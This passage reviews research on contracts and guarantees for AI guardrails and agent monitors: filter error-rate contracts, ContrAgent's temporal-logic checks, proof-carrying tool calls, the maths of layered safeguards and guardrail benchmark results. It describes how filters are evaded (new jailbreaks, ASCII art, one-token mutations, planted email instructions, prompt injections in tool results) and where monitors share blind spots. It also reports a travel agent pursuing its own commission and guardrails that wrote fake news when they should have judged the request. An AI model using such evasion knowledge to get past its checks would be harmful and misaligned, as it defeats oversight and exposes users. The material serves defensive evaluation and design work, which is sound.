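| | Miss rate | At most 5% of the messages that the shop's reviewers label unsafe |
| | False alarm rate | At most 1% of the messages that the reviewers label safe |
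| | Latency | 99% of verdicts within 300 milliseconds |
| | Failure | "No verdict" after any internal error, never "allow" |
| | Version | The same model and threshold until both parties agree to a change |

The supplier's guarantee doesn't cover a message in Polish or one of 9,000 characters. A similar gap in a charger's contract is harmless because the mains supply is not adversarial, but an attacker can exploit this one, and writing in Polish may be the easiest way to defeat the filter. The shop therefore has to check length and language itself, or ask the supplier to guarantee as well that the filter will return "no verdict" for anything outside its limits. The length check is trivial, but the language check needs another classifier, which will make its own errors.

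The assumption about traffic is harder to check because no single message can violate it. The shop has to compare many messages with the June sample and decide whether the mix has changed too much, so the contract would also need to specify a test for that comparison and how much change is acceptable.

The contract has to assign responsibility for failures to both parties. A supplier can promise what its filter will return after an internal error, but not that a response will arrive if the connection breaks. In that case only the shop's software can block the message, so the contract lists that duty among its assumptions.

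The contract also needs a way to decide whether a verdict was right. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, makes the grading procedure one of five parts of a contract. It also puts limits that change faster than the required behaviour in a separate document with its own version number. The shop could do the same with its limits on error rates and delays, so that changing one wouldn't require a new contract.

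Now suppose several suppliers offer replacements. The first also accepts French and guarantees a miss rate of 4% on the June sample, with everything else unchanged. Its contract refines the old one, so the shop can switch. The second cuts the miss rate to 2% but reads only 4,000 characters, so the shop's longer messages would lose their protection. The third offers a miss rate of 4% averaged over English, Spanish and French. The shop can't tell whether this refines the old contract, because good results in French could offset worse ones in Spanish.

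The fourth supplier offers a miss rate of 2% with a false alarm rate of 3%. This isn't a refinement, though many shops would take the offer. On a day with 10,000 safe messages, the filter could block 300 of them instead of 100, and somebody has to decide whether the support staff can handle the complaints. Most choices between filters involve a similar tradeoff, since any change of threshold improves one error rate and worsens the other. Unlike a ranking by F1, which always produces a winner, refinement often leaves two filters unranked.

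### Rules that a program can check exactly

The same shop's refund rules are much easier to put in a contract, because a program can decide whether the agent has kept them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls against assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract consists of two formulas in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each formula combines simple tests of the calls, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an amount is below a limit.

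In Xiao and colleagues' refund example, the agent must obtain approval before it makes a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. The assumption is always true, and the guarantee amounts to

(no refund *until* approval) and *always* (if refund, then amount ≤ $42)

ContrAgent turns each formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads one action at a time and keeps track of which obligations remain. Before a call runs, the automaton takes the proposed action as its next input. If the action would violate the guarantee beyond repair, ContrAgent rejects it, removes it from the record and tells the agent why. The $50 refund below is from the paper, and the other rows apply the same contract:

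| Proposed action | Approval already given? | Amount within limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Obtain approval | | | Allowed |
| Refund $50 | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Refund $42 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The contract needs no threshold and no assumption about traffic. Like any rule-based filter, though, it covers only what its writer foresaw. It doesn't stop the agent from refunding $42 a second time, for example. ContrAgent can count calls, so the shop could add a limit of one refund per session.

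Some rules can't be broken until the session ends. For example, an agent that must send a confirmation after each refund can still send it at the next step. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any such duty at the end and records a failure if the agent still hasn't performed it. It also reports separately whether the agent broke the guarantee or its environment broke the assumption, for instance because a policy service supplied invalid authorisation data. A supplier and an integrator in a dispute would want to know which happened. ContrAgent also checks that some environment could meet each assumption, so that a supplier can't satisfy a contract by assuming the impossible.

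Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures in seven domains. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks on which it was correctly blocked:

| Protection | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
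| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker main model, safety fell to 45% under the prompt alone but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The researchers built the contracts from the same procedures that the benchmark scores against, so the safety figure mainly shows that the translation into logic worked. The success figure is more informative, because exact checks blocked far fewer permitted actions than a language model acting as judge did.

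ContrAgent did less well when the danger came from what a text meant rather than from the steps the agent took. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of agents' behaviour, it caught 87% of the unsafe records, and those it missed were unsafe because of their meaning. In a test with prompt injections hidden in tool results, 82% of the attacks that got past it involved no malicious tool call. Some of them only got the agent to write something in its reply, which a checker of tool calls does not examine.

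### How many requirements are exact

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, asked how much of what people require from agents a program could enforce in this way. They call such checks symbolic guardrails. They took three benchmarks for agents with a narrow job, sorted the requirements one by one, and looked for a check that could enforce each:

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Enforceable requirements |
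|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 |
| Total | | 93 of 126 (74%) |

Most of the checks are very simple. For example, before a tool cancels a ticket, it can verify that the ticket belongs to the customer. Only five of the 93 requirements need temporal logic or tracking information through the system, and all five are medical. ContrAgent's "until" may therefore be useful less often than its plain limits on amounts and arguments.

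Of the other 33 requirements, some concern tone, such as staying neutral, some forbid the agent to make things up, some prescribe the order of steps in a conversation, and the rest need common sense. For instance, an airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and no simple program can recognise every way of asking. Hong and colleagues point out that the airline could block the compensation tool until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this different rule, but customers who ask in a full sentence would get no compensation.

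The researchers also ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without the checks. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents violated enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. With the checks in place there were no violations, by design, because the checks that detect violations also block them. The share of tasks completed did not fall in any comparison, and on CAR-bench it rose from 59% to 72%. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent given a clear error message can try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result.

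The 74% figure has two limitations. A language model wrote the medical requirements, because that benchmark had no safety rules of its own. More importantly, the researchers could count only requirements that somebody had already written down precisely, and these are rare. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents that they reviewed, 49 give the agent no safety requirements, and another 19 give only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven have verifiable rules. The enforceable share is probably much lower for agents with open-ended jobs, such as operating a computer.

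### Actions that need a proof

Fixed checks of this kind can enforce only rules that a program can decide immediately. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) removes this limit by requiring the agent to attach a mathematical proof to every tool call, showing that the call keeps the contract whatever the tool returns. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the part of the system that everyone has to trust can stay small.

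The main example is a travel contract. A family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000 including fees, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so the agent tries to book it. The hotel has no recorded rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't run. The agent then requests a rating, which comes back as 5, too low for a booking. A €900 booking at a hotel rated 8 goes through. Later the agent reads an email with a planted instruction to send the passport to a stranger, and tries to obey. The Airlock doesn't recognise the attack, but it rejects the call because the stranger isn't an approved recipient.

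Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's constraints hold at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one. The proof depends on the Airlock's software and the formal descriptions of what each tool does being correct. If the description of the booking tool left out a cleaning fee, the agent could prove that it stayed within the budget and still overspend. Enforcement also can't fix the problem if the parties sign the wrong contract.

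A formula also cannot determine whether a hotel suits a family. For such questions, the parties choose what the paper calls an expert, such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and agree to treat its answer as true. The Airlock records the expert's rating, so the agent gains nothing by asking again. The agent can then prove that the expert rated the hotel 8, but the hotel may still not suit the family. A guardrail model could also serve as the expert. An integrator could then prove that its product never shows a reply that the guardrail has judged unsafe, though the proof would only be as reliable as the guardrail's judgement.

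### The missing definition of harm

A program can enforce the refund limit because "refund" and "$42" have exact meanings in the shop's software. The main objection to contracts for learned filters is that "harmful" has no such meaning, so nobody can write down the set G of behaviours in which the filter has blocked every harmful message and no others. The shop's contract uses the reviewers' labels instead, so the supplier promises only that its filter's decisions will match those labels on a particular collection of messages.

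Defenders of contracts can reply that this is still a definite promise, because the parties can name the labelled examples, the written policy, the people who label and the traffic sample, with a version number for each. Every supplier then faces the same test, and if the shop complains about a miss, both sides know how to settle it. People buy many ordinary things on similar terms. A wine merchant can promise bottles that a named critic scored above 90, although nobody has a formula for good wine.

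The reply is only as good as the labels, which can contradict each other. Hong and colleagues describe a benchmark in which an agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a sales lead is qualified, but should answer almost the same question in another task where the opening words differ slightly. No single rule fits both labels. The researchers had planned to write explicit policies for 20 benchmarks that lacked them, but gave up because such conflicts were so common. A supplier could still score well on such data by training its filter on quirks of wording, but that would not help customers.

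Even a few mistaken labels matter when the limits are tight. If 5 of every 100 messages marked unsafe are actually fine under the shop's written policy, a filter that applied the policy perfectly would let those five through, and its measured miss rate would be 5%, exactly at the limit. A filter that copied the reviewers' mistakes could score better. The contract can reduce this problem by giving the written policy priority over the labels and setting up a procedure for correcting them, but a person still has to make the final judgement.

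Different groups also mean different things by the same word. One privacy benchmark in Hong and colleagues' review requires an agent to ask permission every time it shares private information, while another requires it to judge from the social context whether sharing is appropriate. A certificate based on either benchmark is useful to an integrator only if the benchmark's labels roughly match the integrator's own idea of harm.

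Specifying the traffic is harder still, because a contract can fix a sample but not what users do next. Each certificate that Bhardwaj and colleagues propose for multi-agent systems covers only the mix of tasks and the model versions stated in it. This avoids overclaiming, but it leaves an integrator with little once its traffic has changed. Bensalem and colleagues, who favour probabilistic contracts, say nobody has yet solved the related problems of how to estimate probabilities from records in which one event influences the next, as happens within a conversation, and how to keep a contract useful as conditions drift away from those of the test.

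Attackers make the drift worse because they look for messages the filter misses. If someone publishes a new jailbreak and a thousand people try it on the shop's agent, the unsafe traffic no longer resembles the June sample. The contract's assumption has then failed, so the filter could miss all thousand messages when the shop most needs it, without the supplier breaking the contract.

The parties can weaken the assumption by replacing the single miss rate with one for each kind of attack. The supplier of the filter in the earlier example could promise to miss at most 2% of plain requests and at most 40% of disguised ones. The shop could then work out the maximum overall miss rate for any mix of the two, and a rise in disguised requests would no longer void the promise. The shop would also see the 40% limit for disguised requests, which the 3.9% average did not show. This approach requires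 more testing, because each kind of attack needs enough examples of its own. The examples must still resemble the attacks that the shop receives.

A jailbreak that nobody had thought of when the parties signed the contract would not fit any of the listed kinds. To cover this, the shop could ask the supplier to promise certain actions, such as retraining and retesting the filter within ten days of a reported attack.

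## How the guarantees of several components combine

A contract for one filter doesn't show how safe the shop's whole agent is. The agent also has a check on refunds and a check on replies, and the shop needs one figure that covers all of them. The calculation depends on whether the components guard against the same danger. If each guards against a different danger, the agent is safe only when all of them work, but if several look for the same danger, only one of them has to catch it.

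### Layers that must all hold

Suppose the input filter, the refund check and the reply check each keep their guarantee in 98% of conversations. Each then fails in 2%. The worst case is that the failures never coincide, so that something goes wrong in 6% of conversations and the agent is safe in the other 94%. For any number of layers that hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)

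This bound needs no assumption about how the failures are related, so the shop can calculate it from the suppliers' separate figures. If the failures were independent, the result would be 0.98³, or 94.1%. If they always occurred in the same conversations, it would be 98%. The bound is less useful with many weak layers. For ten layers at 90%, it gives zero, compared with 35% if the failures were independent.

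The chain rule gives the exact figure:

P(all hold) = P(1 holds) × P(2 holds, given 1) × P(3 holds, given 1 and 2)

The reply check may work better on conversations that the input filter has already cleared of attacks. The chain rule accounts for this, but it requires measuring the reply check on those conversations, which a supplier can't do if it tests its product alone.

### Redundant layers

Suppose the shop adds a second input filter and blocks a message if either filter flags it. An unsafe message gets through only if both filters miss it. If each misses 5% of unsafe messages and their errors are independent, they jointly miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they miss the same messages, they jointly miss 5%, and the second filter catches nothing the first one missed. Each supplier's own figure is 5% in both cases, so the shop can't tell from those figures which case applies.

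Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for controlling high-risk AI systems, sets out what can be said in between. Without further information, the joint miss rate is at most the lower of the two separate rates. If the shop knows the correlation ρ between the misses, it can calculate the joint rate exactly from the separate rates m₁ and m₂:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

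For two filters at 5% and a correlation of 0.4, this comes to 2.15%, more than eight times the figure for independent errors.

Eslamimehr also considers a weakness that all the filters share, such as a new style of jailbreak that none of them had in training. Let γ be the share of unsafe messages that exploit it. If the filters' errors on all other messages are independent, the joint miss rate is at most

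γ + (1 − γ) × m₁ × m₂ × …

With γ at 1%, and filters that each miss 5% of the other messages, the limits are:

| Number of filters | No shared weakness | Shared weakness in 1% of unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.00% |

The guaranteed rate can fall below 1% only if the filters' shared weakness is smaller, no matter how many filters there are or how good they are. Eslamimehr therefore argues for buying filters from different suppliers, with different training data and methods.

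Adding a second filter can also raise the false alarm rate, because either filter can block a safe message. Two filters that each have a false alarm rate of 1% will together block between 1% and 2% of safe messages, and the total is lowest when both block the same ones. A filter that differs a lot from the existing one may therefore catch more attacks but also annoy more customers.

### How often real components miss the same things

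*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap on 560 agent actions that a safety component should block. The components were a set of 174 text patterns, the AgentTrust checker's default rules, and four general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
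| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

The two judges in the table are worth 1.3 layers, and the rules plus one judge are worth 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs of Claude models were worth 1.2 to 1.3 layers, and pairs with a DeepSeek judge were worth 1.3 to 1.4.

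A component's own miss rate was a poor predictor of how much it added to the others. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, but caught two or three of the roughly 20 that got past each group. These figures count the verdict "review", which sends an action to a person, as a miss. If it is counted as a catch, one judge's miss rate falls from 9.8% to 1.4%, and the pattern list adds almost nothing.

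The result for rules and judges is encouraging but fragile. It rests on seven cases that both missed, and Yang does not claim to have shown that they fail independently. The developers had also used much of the test collection to tune or extend the rules. On the part they had not used, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. The tests also did not include anyone attacking the components, and an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them.

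The judges may miss the same actions because some actions are hard for any language model to recognise. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of their excess joint misses to this difficulty, depending on the method. This would help explain why changing supplier made so little difference. Reliability engineers have long known that redundant systems have the same problem, because their reliability depends on how often the parts fail together.

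In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards separately and then in combination, on two open models from 2023. They predicted that a harmful request would get past a combination only if it had got past every safeguard in it separately. On the main test model, a stack of six safeguards let through 57% of the requests, compared with a predicted 47%. The best of the six let through 65% alone, so stacking helped, but less than half as much as predicted. On the other model, the stack let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

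The prediction for harmless requests was also too optimistic. Of 100 such requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone, but the assembled stack refused 83. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, so the assembled system behaves differently from its parts. The formulas for redundant layers assume that every filter judges the same text, so they don't apply to such a stack.

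Neither study paired two dedicated guardrail models, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. A test laboratory could supply data on such pairs at little extra cost by giving every product the same test set and publishing each product's verdict on each numbered item. An integrator could then count the items that any two products both missed, without seeing the items themselves.

### A chain of three contracts

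Bensalem and colleagues propose an architecture for layers that must all hold. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. A language model turns this into a plan, which three layers check with the information available at each stage:

| Layer | New information | Assumes | Guarantees |
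|---|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the policies and the user's role | An authorised person made the request | The plan follows the request and breaks no rule |
| Operational | Sensor data about the building | The plan follows the request and breaks no rule | The robot acts only in conditions for which it is certified |
| Functional | The robot's movements as they happen | Conditions are as certified, and the speed limit holds | No collision, limited force, and a safe stop if something goes wrong |

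Each layer guarantees what the next layer assumes. The user layer rejects a plan that would take the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer cancels the visit to room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. It also sets a speed limit for a dim corridor, which the functional layer then relies on. When furniture blocks the way in room 18, the functional layer reports back so that the system can make a new plan.

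Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the calculation with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers:

| Method | What it requires | Probability that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| Bound without independence | The three separate figures | At least 0.770 |
| Simple product | Independence as well | 0.787 |
| Chain rule | Figures for plans that passed the earlier layers | 0.857 |

The last result is higher because they assume the operational and functional layers do better, at 0.94 and 0.96, on plans that have passed the earlier checks. They did not measure this improvement, which they say will vary between deployments. A weak layer is hard to make up for elsewhere. If the operational layer fell to 0.75, the bound would fall to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 would bring it back only to 0.73.

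Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It starts from the 0.770 and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and the paper presents the result as a higher minimum. It is actually a maximum, because it counts as safe the cases in which all three layers fail. In the paper's example, the formula gives 0.830, but the exact value for the same inputs is 0.826. The difference is small, but a certificate based on the formula would overstate the guarantee.

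Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer could do all this, because the necessary facts become available at different times. A check before departure can't establish that room 15 will be in use. A controller that prevents collisions can't determine whether the robot should have set out, and it acts too late for the answer to help. One component could make all three checks in turn, but Bensalem and colleagues would regard it as three layers with hidden boundaries, so nobody could certify them separately.

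This is a good argument for checking at several stages, but part of it is true by definition, since any component that checks at three stages counts as three layers. The argument also fits robots better than software. The shop's agent must follow policy and look up an order's current state, but it has no moving parts for a functional layer to control.

The paper answers several alternative views:

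- **Training could make the model safe without separate layers.** Bensalem and colleagues see training as a complement that helps with perception and language, while contracts make certification possible.
- **Yes-or-no guarantees are better than probabilities.** They agree where such guarantees are achievable, but think that a whole system can't have them when both the model and its surroundings are unpredictable.
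- **Three checks take too long.** They limit the proposal to agents that have time to plan, and suggest running some checks in parallel.
- **A safe system may be useless.** They concede that a layer could earn its certificate by blocking everything, and that their theory doesn't address this.

Two problems remain open besides estimation and drift. First, if several layers use the same language model, one weakness can defeat them all, and even different models share much of their training data. Second, the architecture covers only one agent. If agents exchange messages, one can mislead another without giving an openly malicious instruction, so a further layer would have to trace each instruction back to an authorised person.

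### A guarantee that needs the main model

The components described so far can stop a problem they detect. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail model that only gives advice. It labels a request as harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. The software adds this advice to requests labelled harmful, and the main model then writes the reply. This is meant to avoid needless refusals. For example, if someone asks for an erotic story, a blocking filter would refuse, but the main model can write a romantic one within its own rules.

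The contract has two parts:

- The guardian flags at least 1 − α of harmful requests, so α is its miss rate.
- When the guardian flags a request, the main model gives a safe reply with probability at least 1 − β.

Huang and colleagues prove that the advisory system's expected risk exceeds that of a blocking filter by at most β. The miss rate α doesn't appear in this result because both systems use the same guardian and miss the same requests, but it still affects the total risk.

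Suppose a guardian with a miss rate of 10% receives 1,000 harmful requests. It flags 900 and misses 100. A blocking filter would stop all 900. As an adviser, the same guardian depends on the main model:

| Main model | β | Flagged requests that get an unsafe reply | Requests the guardian missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows advice well | 2% | 18 | 100 |
| Follows advice badly | 20% | 180 | 100 |

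The guardian is identical in both rows, so testing the guardian alone could not distinguish them. The software can reduce β to zero by forcing the main model to refuse every flagged request, but the system then becomes a blocking filter again and loses the benefit of advice.

Huang and colleagues argue that β should be tiny in practice because a specific explanation makes a refusal more likely, but they did not measure it. Their guardian correctly handled 86% of harmful test requests, which is evidence about α. When they compared the main model's replies with and without advice, a judge preferred the advised replies in 63% of one set of cases and 69% of another. But those requests were harmless, with typing errors or questions that the model couldn't honestly answer, so the comparisons don't show whether the model refuses dangerous requests when advised to. An attacker might also raise β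 by telling the main model to ignore any warning attached to the message.

A laboratory could certify the guardian's miss rate by testing the guardian alone, but a certificate for β would also have to specify the main model. The main model's supplier could instead promise a safe reply to 98% of flagged requests, but that promise would still depend on the guardian, because β varies with the explanations the guardian writes. For two blocking filters, the shop could calculate the joint miss rate from separate tests on the same items. It can't do this for an adviser and a main model, because getting the final reply requires running the two together.

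## Guardrail benchmarks and what they found

The contract for the shop's filter relied on messages labelled by the shop's own reviewers. Few integrators have the resources to build such a test, and a supplier would have to pass a different one for each customer. A public benchmark could serve as a shared test suite. Several already cover guardrails from many suppliers, though their makers designed them to compare products rather than certify them.

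*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) is the broadest collection, combining 40 datasets. *Poly-Guard*, also known as GuardSet-X, tests guardrails against written policies. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measures cost and delay as well as accuracy. The comparisons by Harsh and colleagues and by Artificial Analysis reused existing datasets.

| Benchmark | Owner and funding | Test items | Source of the labels |
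|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench | European Commission's Joint Research Centre | 40 datasets of prompts and conversations | People, or the way the dataset was built |
| Poly-Guard | Universities and Virtue AI, with public and private grants | Over 100,000 machine-written items | The instruction to the model that wrote each item |
| BELLS-O | Independent researchers, with a UK government grant | 1,400 requests, 1,300 exchanges and 15,475 prompts in jailbreak form | The researchers |
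| Harsh and colleagues | Domyn, an AI company | 79,331 prompts | Mostly an automated toxicity scorer |
| Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis, in partnership with Nvidia | 7,232 prompts | The makers of three public datasets |

### Who decides what is unsafe

GuardBench has no harm taxonomy of its own. Its 40 datasets categorize harm in different ways, so Bassani and Sanchez reduced every label to safe or unsafe. Nineteen of the datasets contain only unsafe items, so a filter that blocked everything would score perfectly on them. Bassani and Sanchez therefore advise using these 19 to find weaknesses, not to claim strengths.

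Poly-Guard draws on more than 150 policy documents, such as platform rules, bar association guidance and the EU's AI Act. GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules from them in eight domains. Models with few safety restrictions then wrote requests that broke a specific rule, along with harmless requests on the same topic. Each label therefore has a written reason, which is rare. But the label records what the model was told to write, which may differ from what it wrote. Virtue AI, which helped fund the work and employs some of its authors, sells guardrails.

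Waibl and colleagues did more by hand. Their requests cover 11 categories of harm and a benign group, and come from the researchers, older datasets and a language model. Two of the researchers approved every request. They checked the replies less thoroughly, reading 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones. They left out borderline cases, which makes the labels more reliable and the test easier.

In the test by Harsh and colleagues, 85% of the items, including all the safe ones, come from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Google's Perspective API, an automated scorer, had rated each text for toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues counted texts scoring above 0.5 as unsafe. Bassani and Sanchez had excluded this dataset from GuardBench because its labels came from an automated tool. A guardrail that disagrees with Perspective loses points in this test even if a human reader would agree with the guardrail.

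Artificial Analysis used 5,083 real, human-labelled prompts from ToxicChat, 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. XSTest includes safe prompts with dangerous-sounding words to check for needless refusals. WildGuardTest comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also makes WildGuard, one of the models in the ranking.

### What the guardrails caught

BELLS-O gives the most detailed picture of current products. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers, some of them dedicated guardrails and others general-purpose models that the researchers prompted to act as filters. These are some of the best results for each task:

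| Task | System | Harmful items caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 (general-purpose) | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injections | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |

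On plain harmful requests, the best dedicated guardrails and the best general-purpose models were equally accurate, but the dedicated ones were about five times faster at the median. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models did better overall because they raised fewer false alarms. Lakera Guard's false alarm rate was 82%, but Waibl and colleagues had wrapped harmless questions in the language of a jailbreak and labelled them safe. An integrator that wants to block every jailbreak attempt, whatever it asks for, would consider many of those alarms correct.

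Almost every system did poorly against requests drawn in ASCII art, with letters made out of typed characters. The median system caught 11.6% of these attacks. The two detectors that did catch them also flagged most harmless ASCII art.

Costs depended heavily on how the tester ran the model. Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents per 1,000 requests when it handled them one at a time and 0.4 cents in batches. In an earlier abstract covering 28 systems, Waibl and colleagues reported that dedicated guardrails cost about a tenth as much as general-purpose models. They withdrew that general claim in the later version.

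Poly-Guard shows that a guardrail's overall score may mean little for a particular business. Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 83.5 out of 100 on cybersecurity but only 5.3 on rules from the AI Act. The smaller of two Granite Guardian models scored 90.4 on finance and 63.8 on code. Newer versions also don't improve evenly. Llama Guard's average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 29 in the first version to 61 in the fourth, but its hate speech score fell between the third and the fourth.

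The same benchmark also tests robustness. The researchers took unsafe items that five leading guardrails had all caught and added text designed to mislead a guardrail. Granite Guardian 5B then missed 93% of them and WildGuard missed 20%, a difference that did not appear in the ordinary scores.

### A drop of 57 points

The best-known warning about such scores is *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young tested ten open guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, followed by WildGuard at 82.8% and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B at 81.0%. A community version of the first Llama Guard came last, at 38.0%.

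Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts presented a request as research or company business. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the model may have seen the public prompts during training, a problem called contamination, but adds that the data can't prove it.

For some models, part of the reported drop has a simpler cause, which is that the two sets contain different numbers of harmless prompts. The public set has 500 harmless chats, and the new set has only ten harmless prompts. A filter that rarely blocks anything will therefore score well on the public set and poorly on the new one, even if it catches the same share of attacks in both. The table below corrects for this by counting only harmful prompts. Its figures are calculated from Young's published percentages,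 and the ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts.

| Model | Reported drop, in points | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3 8B was about equally poor on both sets, so we cannot infer anything about new attacks from its 26-point drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which Young recommends considering for its small drop, caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real and still need an explanation.

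The labels probably account for much of it. Young's harmful prompts include a customer's request for a late refund because her grandmother has died, and the question "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" Many shops would want their agent to answer both, and a model trained to detect dangerous content should not be expected to block the refund request. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied the same standard but not that Qwen3Guard's makers or buyers share it.

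The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. Young's public examples are open requests for a phishing email or a way into a corporate network, while the new ones hide the purpose behind a plausible job. Guardrails can fail on unfamiliar wording without having memorised anything. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* points out that some defences can't handle new kinds of jailbreak because their makers developed them using only a narrow range of attacks. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, found that adding a single token deceived guardrail models 44.5% of the time on average.

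BELLS-O provides some evidence against simple memorisation. About 60% of its harmful requests were new, and Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9% of all the harmful requests. Even if every request it missed was new, it caught more than 91% of the new ones. The two studies may have interpreted the model's verdicts differently, since Waibl and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful, while Young's account of the method mentions only safe and unsafe labels. Still, a model that had only memorised public prompts could not have done so well on new ones. Qwen3Guard seems to recognise openly harmful requests whether or not they are new, but to miss requests whose harm depends on context or on a strict definition.

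A tester could check for contamination by writing new prompts that closely match the public ones in topic, wording and difficulty, and labeling them by the same rules. If a guardrail scored much lower on the new prompts, contamination would be the most likely reason.

Young also found that two guardrails sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. An automated search identified such answers in 13.6% of the outputs from Nvidia's Nemotron Safety 8B and 11.1% of those from IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. When a user asked for a sample of fake news, for instance, Granite Guardian wrote the article. An integrator should never show a guardrail's raw output to customers, and a conformance test should count such an answer as a failure.

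### Other ways to know the test in advance

A supplier can gain an advantage without training on the test items, because many datasets also include a training set that suppliers may legitimately use. In GuardBench, a small model trained on ToxicChat's training set had the best F1 on its test set, 0.82, but scored 0.58 on the combined English prompts, where the leading guardrails scored about 0.85. The ToxicChat score is accurate for that dataset, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a general measure.

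Waibl and colleagues found a subtler advantage in their first run. A small Mistral model caught 97% of harmful items and led by a wide margin. The researchers became suspicious because another Mistral model had written the synthetic items. After different models paraphrased those items, the score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Presumably the Mistral model was responding to the related model's writing style. A conformance suite with machine-written items would therefore need items from models unrelated to any product under test, which is difficult when so many guardrails are built on the same few base models.

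Some testers now publish warnings about contamination. Mozilla.ai's page *Nemotron Content Safety*, in the any-guardrail library, lists test results for Nvidia's 4B model with a column for contamination. The column flags the result on Aegis, a dataset from Nvidia.

### Why the rankings disagree

The same guardrail can look excellent on one test and unusable on another. Qwen3Guard had a false alarm rate of 0.0% in BELLS-O, but a smaller version had a rate of about 46% in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, even though both teams counted "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. The size difference is unlikely to explain this gap. BELLS-O leaves out borderline content, while the safe items in the other test include texts just under the toxicity threshold.

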